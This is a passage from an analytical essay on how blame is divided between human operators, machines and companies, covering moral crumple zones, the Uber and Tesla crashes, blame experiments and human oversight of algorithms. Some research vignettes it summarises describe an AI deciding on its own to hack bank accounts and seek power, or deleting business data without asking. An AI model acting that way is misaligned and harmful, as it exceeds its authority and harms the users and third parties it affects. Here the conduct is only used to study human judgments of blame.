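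These pilots had better information than the operators at Three Mile Island, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover from a fairly simple problem. Their excuse has more to do with their ability to fly by hand. In *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (Slate, 2016), Elish explained that they had to take over at an altitude and in weather where modern pilots almost always leave the flying to the autopilot. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, watching the automation more than flying.

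Airlines had bought these aircraft partly because they seemed to make pilots' mistakes less dangerous. In 1986, before the A320, Airbus's first fly-by-wire airliner, came to market, an aviation expert told a newspaper that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects that people treat it as superior to the pilot until it disengages, and then expect the pilot to outperform it.

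### What an autopilot's certificate covers

Elish argues that safety certification builds this expectation into the rules. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. A separate, decades-old federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

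Suppose an autopilot disconnects in a storm, sounds its alarm and gives the pilot the required number of seconds to take over. It has met its standard, whatever happens next. If the pilot is startled, out of practice and confused by contradictory warnings, and the plane crashes, the cause lies in how the pilot and the machine worked together. But the certificate covers only the machine, so investigators who check each part against its standard will find that only the pilot fell short.

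This is the most original part of her paper, though it fits Air France 447 less well than she implies. The FAA guidance she cites is for small aircraft, not airliners, and the flight was French. The pilot also wasn't the only part of the system that failed, since the investigators traced the accident back to the frozen tubes. Her argument better explains what happens after the handover. By then the autopilot had done everything it was supposed to do, and every later mistake was the crew's.

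### Why nobody blamed the Therac-25 technicians

Not every accident with a complex machine produces a moral crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had delivered none, so the technician would give the dose again. Despite the technicians' role, a 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake".

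Elish suggests several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The press reported the accidents about a year after the first overdose. By then, she says, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong, except that patients said they felt pain. The machine had also clearly failed to do what its makers intended.

| | Three Mile Island | Air France 447 | Therac-25 |
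|---|---|---|---|
| What the operators could tell | That something was wrong, but not what | That the autopilot had disconnected, amid confusing warnings | Almost nothing |
| What the automation did | Shut the reactor down and started backup pumps | Disconnected and sounded an alarm, as designed | Gave overdoses and reported that it had not |
| When the headline Elish quotes appeared | Two weeks after the accident | Three years after the accident | About a year after the first overdose |
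| What the headline blamed | Human error | The pilots | The computer |

Air France 447 counts against the first of these reasons. The headline that blamed the pilots came after a three-year investigation, so a long investigation is not enough to keep blame off an operator. The third reason depends on whether "the machine" means the automatic controls or the whole reactor. At Three Mile Island the automatic controls worked but the relief valve jammed, and few people would say that a reactor with a jammed valve was working as designed. Three accidents are too few to show which difference mattered most. Clear proof of a defect probably helped the technicians a good deal, because without it their wrong commands would have been an obvious thing to blame.

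Even then, the headline named a computer rather than the company that made it, which shows that an operator can escape blame without the institution being blamed instead.

### Scapegoats, public perception and the law

A scapegoat is usually someone others choose to blame. If the managers at Three Mile Island had agreed to save themselves by accusing the night shift, that would have been scapegoating. Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone is broader. One can form even if everyone is honest, because it arises from how a system divides control and how people then describe it. For example, an engineer truthfully reports that the autopilot disconnected correctly, an investigator lists the crew's errors, and an editor picks the part of the story that fits in a headline.

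A moral crumple zone also protects the technology, which scapegoating need not do. People still believe that the machine is sound and that the human was its faulty part, so they can keep the same design and replace the operator.

Elish writes about how the public perceives blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She expects these perceptions to influence the law through news coverage and accident reports. She also thinks people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights.

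The person who takes the blame may not work with the system at all. When Google first published the accident record of its self-driving test cars in 2015, it blamed human drivers for all twelve crashes. Elish observed in Slate that ten were rear-end collisions. She suggested that the cars may have helped cause the crashes by driving more cautiously than the people behind them expected. This is a guess, and she allows that such collisions may simply be common in Palo Alto's stop-and-go traffic.

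### The death in Tempe

A driver supervising a car that drives itself is in much the same position as an airline pilot. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automated lane change with the turn signal. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that year that drivers could "almost" take their hands off the wheel, but that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility".

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit at the wheel, monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of the driver looking down and then gasping just before the impact. Within days Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against the driver.

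Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites press reports that the Volvo's system would otherwise have been expected to stop the car in time. Her account ends with the driver facing possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

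The NTSB issued its final findings in November 2019. Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

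In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's paper anticipated the criminal outcome well, since the driver was the only person the state punished. The investigation fits Elish's account less closely. In a full moral crumple zone the technology would appear faultless, but federal investigators described its failures in detail and criticised the company that built it. Still, the NTSB separates a probable cause from contributing ones, and it put the driver first and her employer second. Someone who read only the first line of the findings would have learned about the driver's phone but not about the software.

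### Was the driver simply at fault?

The obvious objection is that this driver deserved blame. Police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television programme. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, but choosing to stream a programme is different from letting one's mind wander. The NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

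Elish words her definition of a moral crumple zone in two ways, so it does not settle whether the driver fits it. In one version, the operator had "limited control" over the system. In the other, operators take the blame for accidents "not entirely in their control". The second version is too loose to be useful, since hardly any accident is entirely in one person's control. The driver is a doubtful case under the first version because, although she could not change the software or turn the Volvo's braking back on, she could have looked up and braked.

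A more careful claim is that she was to blame for her own conduct and also took some of the blame that belonged to Uber. As with the night guard and the burglar, her fault does not cancel Uber's. Whether she served as a moral crumple zone depends on whether anyone else was held responsible for what only Uber controlled. The NTSB faulted Uber in its findings, but no court punished anyone for the decision to run the car without its automatic brakes.

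That may not have been unjust. A prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind, which is much easier with one person and a phone than with a decision spread across a company's engineering teams. But as a result, prosecutors tend to charge the operator first, even when the official account of an accident names several parties.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil case in Florida had a different result. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. He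 then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn the driver or apply its emergency brakes. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee blamed himself at once, telling the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, that watching for stop signs was his job, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

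Tesla had reason to doubt that McGee was paying attention. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automated steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere.

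The company had also aired a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but it frankly describes a moral crumple zone.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked three safety features: a location limit that would have kept Autopilot off such roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for phantom threats and cause rear-end collisions.

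Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the accident was "entirely the doing of a driver" who had overridden every safety feature, and that no car in the world, including the state-of-the-art Model S, could have prevented it. This defence makes the driver a moral crumple zone by presenting the car as sound and the human as reckless. Blaming the driver had worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company.

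In August 2025 the jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) described this as the first time that anyone had held Tesla partly liable for the misuse of Autopilot. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the jury's awards as $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, from which Tesla's bill follows:

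| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | about $243 million |

McGee's 67 per cent share comes to about $86.4 million. He will not pay it under this verdict because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that he had already settled with the victims.

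McGee's guilt does not lessen Tesla's morally, but it does reduce Tesla's share in a calculation like this one, because the percentages must add up to 100. Each point that moves from Tesla to the driver saves the company $1.29 million in compensation. Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would be about $128 million. If the courts accept that, each point would also lower the cap by $3.87 million. A manufacturer therefore has a large financial interest in increasing the driver's share of the blame, even when it cannot escape liability altogether.

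In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states backed Tesla in July, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported.

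In September, the victims' side answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

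One argument on Tesla's side repeats the mistake about the guard and the burglar. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the advocacy group noted that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible, then said the punitive award had no legal basis. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and even if McGee behaved worse than Tesla, that would not make Tesla's conduct acceptable. Tesla's own argument is better. Florida law requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter for punitive damages, and a state appeals court refused in 2025 to allow them on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

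The verdict shows that blame does not always end up with the operator. The jurors heard the driver, McGee, admit fault, gave him two thirds of the responsibility, and still held the manufacturer liable. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) took this as a warning that a "blame the driver" strategy may not persuade juries. One verdict is weak evidence for that, particularly with an appeal pending. McGee is also a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator.

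The case does support Elish's point about timing. McGee's confession was on record within minutes, but the evidence about the car came out only after years of litigation. Electrek reported that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. If nobody had had the money and motive to keep looking, the first account of the crash would probably have remained the only one.

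Those people existed partly because the victims were bystanders. A driver who sues over his own crash has to overcome his own mistakes, but nobody could say that Benavides Leon should have been watching the road. The victim in Tempe was also a bystander, but the public dispute there was a criminal case, and the prosecutor chose whom to pursue.

### How the two mechanisms differ

Agency laundering and moral crumple zones both leave out an institution's choices. In laundering, the machine seems to have made the decision, whereas in a moral crumple zone it seems to have been working, or about to work, until a person caused the failure. For example, the journalist Mike Gray said in the 1999 documentary about Three Mile Island that "the plant would have saved itself" if the operators had not shut off the pumps.

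Laundering also requires the institution to portray the process in a way that obscures its own part in the result, whereas a moral crumple zone can form without this. The plant's managers did not have to portray the reactor as wise or impartial for reporters to write about human error. An institution can still encourage people to blame the operator, as Tesla did when it told the court that McGee alone had caused the crash.

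Agency laundering shifts blame to technology, while moral crumple zones shift it to a human operator, so a remedy for one can encourage the other. Someone who objects to laundering may insist that no decision be left to a computer and that a named person approve each one. If that person has neither the time nor the information to judge the decisions, the requirement gives the institution someone to blame.

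An institution can also use both accounts. Tesla came close to doing so when it said in a commercial that its car was driving itself and argued in court that the driver was in control. But the two claims concerned different occasions, and the commercial was meant to sell cars, not to avoid having to give reasons. Tesla also maintains that Musk's similar statements described what its cars would do in future.

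In the benefits case, the insurance company could attribute the same decision first to its software and then to the clerk. When the customer complains that his payments have stopped, the company writes that its system found he had returned to work, and doesn't mention the clerk. A month later, a regulator asks about the case, and the company replies that its software only makes recommendations and that an employee approved this one without checking it. The company doesn't say in either letter that it never showed the clerk the payroll record.

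## What experiments show about who gets blamed

The insurance company's two letters would protect it only if the customer believed the software had made the decision and the regulator believed the clerk had. Companies do offer such explanations. When Lufthansa's domestic fares rose sharply after its biggest competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt in 2017, the airline blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's cartel office responded that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Several groups of researchers have tested whether companies can avoid blame this way.

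### Failing through a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested the official's remark with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm, programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, for the other 73. The experimenters picked one puzzle at random and paid the bonus only if the answer was right.

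Participants also judged the person on whom their own bonus depended. They could raise or cut that person's pay by up to €4, and they named an amount for each possible case before they knew which one had occurred. On average they gave these rewards:

| | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, delegate was a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure, delegate was an algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |
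| Success, delegate was a person | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Success, delegate was an algorithm | €2.38 | €2.70 |

Only the gap in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame for a bad outcome to a machine but not to another person.

Their data support this only weakly. They compared delegators with non-delegators within each group, but did not test whether the gap was larger for algorithms than for people, which is what the conclusion requires. Those who delegated to the algorithm also earned about 32 cents more after a success. That difference could be chance, but the judges may simply have approved of using the algorithm. The judges were also lenient with everyone, giving even failures a small reward on average.

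About 56 per cent of participants delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person. Chance could easily produce that difference, so it is no clear evidence that participants used the machine to shield themselves from blame. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as those who shared it with a person.

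Köbis and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people cheated more when they delegated a task to AI than when they did it themselves. The participants may have felt less guilty about cheating through a machine, but this result does not show whether other people would have blamed them less.

### Outrage at algorithms that discriminate

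The best-replicated evidence that a machine reduces blame comes from Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They based their main story on a recruitment algorithm that Amazon had developed and scrapped. In the story, a technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers because women's applications get lower ratings at the first stage of the process. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and half read that a self-learning algorithm did.

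In one study by Bigman and colleagues, 770 Americans rated their outrage at discrimination against women at 73 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. They also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the person (59 versus 75). When the researchers controlled for perceived prejudice, the difference in outrage disappeared. They infer that people are less outraged by an algorithm because they do not think it dislikes women. This is plausible, but participants reported both judgments in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

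The result was not significant in the first 240 people (p = 0.098), and Bigman and colleagues then recruited several hundred more. Adding participants after looking at the data makes a false positive more likely, but they registered the plan to do so, and five more studies found the same effect for discrimination by race, age and gender. The largest, with about 1,500 people in Britain, found the smallest effect, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. All the studies come from the same research group and use similar stories.

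Bigman and colleagues found that participants were also less likely to hold AeonTech responsible when it had discriminated through an algorithm, even though they could have blamed the company instead of the software. In the last of the eight studies, participants were less likely to find the company legally liable as well. The company also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality. However, participants were angrier if they learned that the algorithm's programmers were men at a firm known for sexism, which gave participants a human motive to blame.

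Public bodies may not get the same benefit. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that citizens held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. The two projects differ in country, type of institution and main question (outrage or responsibility), so it is hard to tell why their results disagree.

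The Dutch participants did assign less responsibility to a public body when an outside supplier had developed the algorithm. If the same is true of companies, people would blame the insurance company less for matching software it bought than for software it wrote. Yet in both cases the company would have made the same choice to stop payments when a name matched.

### A person and a machine who both make mistakes

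Awad and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to a moral crumple zone in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. They asked people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human.

Experiments on cars have produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. People may generally blame the machine less when a human has also erred, but the existing evidence does not establish this.

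An AI system can also make a person look more negligent. In mock-jury experiments about radiologists who missed an abnormality on a scan, jurors have been harsher when an AI system had spotted the abnormality than when it had missed it too. This can be fair, because a radiologist who overrules a correct warning had information that a colleague without the system did not. But radiologists have good reason to overrule a system that raises many false alarms, and a juror who hears about only one patient doesn't see those false alarms.

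Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found blame moving from a human to a machine, the reverse of what Elish described, although they called their paper *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*. They studied people who exchanged messages using replies suggested by an AI. When a conversation went badly, participants gave the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given to the other person.

### What makes an overseer feel responsible

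Operators may also blame themselves, as McGee did after the crash in Key Largo. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen listed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six. For others, an AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

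Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options did not change how responsible participants considered the developer. The results for the AI system are less clear. According to the abstract, its responsibility rating did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

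The last emergency was rigged so that the drone would crash whatever the participant did. Participants with two options could no more prevent the crash than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. This suggests that the appearance of a choice can be enough to make people accept responsibility. An institution could exploit this by giving its operators a choice between options that don't help.

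Another possible explanation is that people in that group had less reason to feel they were doing badly. In the first nine emergencies, the single available action was always the right one, so they had seen fewer crashes. Faas and colleagues also measured only what overseers thought of themselves, not whether other people would have blamed them. They did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone or employed the overseer.

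### When people can blame the developer

If participants can blame only a human or a machine, an experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred to blame a company. Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, reports five studies, one of which added the developer as a party to blame. All five used versions of a story in which a conversation between a man and an AI system leads to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts, in most versions by the AI. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone heavily.

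| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks only for money; AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| AI decides to seek power and to hack | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| User tells the AI to hack; developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks only for money; developer had skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

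Participants blamed the developer when they could. In the last version, they blamed the developer more than the AI that had chosen to rob the bank, and more than twice as much as the user. That user had also left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, against the developer's instructions, but participants blamed him less than the user in the second row.

The developer in Carro and Lagnado's stories was plainly at fault, because it had either released a system that it knew could help to attack banks or failed to test the system properly. No story included a developer that had taken reasonable care, so the results don't show that people blame AI companies whenever they get the chance. The stories also had no deployer, since the user dealt directly with the developer's product.

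Another of their studies suggests a different possible reason why the user's blame fell. Instead of adding a developer, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money scored 28, lower than when there was a negligent developer. Participants may therefore blame a person less whenever a story contains more parties, even if the additional party is another piece of software, which would be a small-scale case of the problem of many hands. However, this compares groups recruited for different studies, and the drop from 50 to 36 when the developer was added was only just significant (p = 0.044).

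In most of these versions, participants still gave the AI a good deal of blame, even with a negligent company in the story. The AI's rating was almost the same whether or not the developer was present. Someone who believes that only people and companies can be responsible would have expected the rating to fall when the developer was included.

### Where the AI's share goes

Because a jury cannot order an AI system to pay, Nguyen and colleagues studied what people do with the blame they have assigned to an AI when they learn that it cannot legally bear any. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. After some training in how the law defines fault, the jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed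 the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so much more often in the manuscript and data cases (37 to 40 per cent of verdicts) than in the other two (10 to 16 per cent), even though the researchers had written the manuscript and data cases so that the company contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

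Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three jurors had each first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but their new divisions differed widely. The last column shows what the company would owe for a loss of $100,000 if each defendant paid only its own share.

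| | Victim | Company | User | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Juror who spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Juror who moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

The third juror cut the company's share even though a party had dropped out. The victim would also recover $15,000 less under that verdict than under the first juror's.

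Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against two standards. Under the first, the company should take all the blame for what its AI did, as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. By that standard, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Under the second, the remaining parties need only keep their relative shares of the blame, and blame leaked in 27 per cent.

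The 27 per cent figure is better evidence that people shield companies, because the 73 per cent includes jurors like the second one, who favoured nobody and only made the numbers add up to 100. When a party cannot pay, American courts often divide its share in the same way. Even the 27 per cent probably includes some jurors who changed their minds about the case for unrelated reasons. Some jurors did what an opponent of agency laundering would want. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

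In the final part of the experiment, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect compensation. Some were told about rules with a threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. A juror who wants a particular result can get around such a rule with a small change, and one lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent while giving the same reasons as before. But only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not been told about one. Most jurors seem to have reported whom they thought was at fault rather than choosing percentages to produce a particular payment.

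People may judge who should pay for harm differently from who is to blame for it. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and colleagues, who found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

### Why blame moves in opposite directions

Blame decreased in the experiments on algorithms and fell on a person in those on drivers, but in both cases people blamed the machine less than the human. Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with a person who did the same job, while Awad and colleagues compared a machine with the person beside it. At AeonTech there was no operator to blame in the algorithm's place, so there was less outrage overall, whereas the car had a driver. A single tendency to blame machines less than people could therefore help to produce both agency laundering and moral crumple zones.

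Carro and Lagnado's remaining study supports this. They reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a man for money and he decided to hack the bank. He scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. The party that only asked for money scored 50 if it was human and 26 if it was an AI. However, these results come from one story about one crime, and the tendency has exceptions besides the work on automated drivers. Carro and Lagnado cite Malle and colleagues (2015), who found that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make a utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma.

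Whether the person had a real choice also mattered in experiments with several different designs. A user who ordered a hack got much more blame than one who asked for money and could not have expected a crime. Drone overseers felt less responsible when they had only one button. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who could have acted on a correct warning. These responses are reasonable, since freedom and knowledge are conditions of blame, but people can misjudge how much choice someone had, as the drone overseers did about themselves.

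None of these experiments tests a case like the benefits clerk's, in which an employee approves a machine's recommendation on behalf of an employer that people can also blame. In Carro and Lagnado's stories the human is a customer, and Faas and colleagues left out the employer. Researchers could vary whether the clerk has ten minutes or thirty seconds and whether she can see the payroll record, then ask participants to rate separately how much they blame her, the insurance company and the software's developer. If participants blamed her just as much when she had no means of checking, that would be direct evidence of a moral crumple zone.

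There is weaker evidence that people blame a system more when it seems human-like. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, who found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Yet Nguyen and colleagues found that the fault jurors assigned to the AI was barely correlated with how much they thought AI systems could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11). Either correlation could be due to chance. But the researchers asked about the systems jurors used in daily life, not the one in the case, and two thirds of the jurors scored those systems zero for both pain and pleasure. With so little variation in the answers, a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

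## How much a human supervisor can change

The benefits clerk is a moral crumple zone only if people blame her for more than she could control. Experimenters can measure blame by asking people to rate it from 0 to 100. Control is harder to judge, because someone can have full authority to stop a system and still have little chance of noticing when to stop it. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago.

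### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of solving them. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to do without them, but still leave them the tasks nobody has found a way to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

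Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once. And since the alarm probably means something unusual has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. The pilots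 of Air France 447 were in this position when their autopilot disconnected.

Bainbridge's point about fading skills also applies to AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as part of its evidence that relying on AI can erode expertise, even in safety-critical work.

An operator may also have to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge considered a more serious irony and called "an impossible task". The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than a person. The operator cannot retrace its calculations in real time and can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is probably too poor to check it.

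That argument depends on why the owners installed the computer. The insurance company's software is faster than a clerk, but it is no better at telling apart two men with the same name. A clerk could easily tell them apart if she could see their dates of birth. Her task is impossible only because the company did not show her the records.

Bainbridge's remedies were also up to employers and designers. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training,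 since their operators get the least practice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) describes two kinds of mistake that this bias can cause. A clerk makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission if she follows its advice despite evidence against it. The benefits clerk's mistake was neither, because the software did make a recommendation and she had no evidence against it.

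Green cites a 2020 study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they really were, although nobody had ordered them to follow it. Other studies found that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. In some experiments, explaining the output led people to trust incorrect recommendations more.

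But relying on a system is often reasonable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it then makes sense to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for some time, people can slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Suppose the insurance company's software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a proper check takes ten minutes while a quick one takes thirty seconds. Finding that one mistake by checking every case properly would take about 158 extra hours, or four working weeks. The company may decide this is too expensive. But if it expects its clerks to clear a case every thirty seconds, it has accepted that they will miss the mistake, and it cannot fairly blame the result on one clerk's carelessness.

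### What Green found in 41 oversight policies

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green reviewed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws and bills from several continents, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk-assessment tools. He sorted them into three approaches:

| What the policy demands | Documents | Green's objection |
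|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Human discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People often overrule it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines this precisely, and the usual ingredients do not reliably help |

American judges in several jurisdictions have frequently overridden algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London instead trusted their system too much, and Green thinks both groups made decisions worse.

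He also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges see COMPAS scores but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without them. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may only accompany decisions that a judge would have reached anyway.

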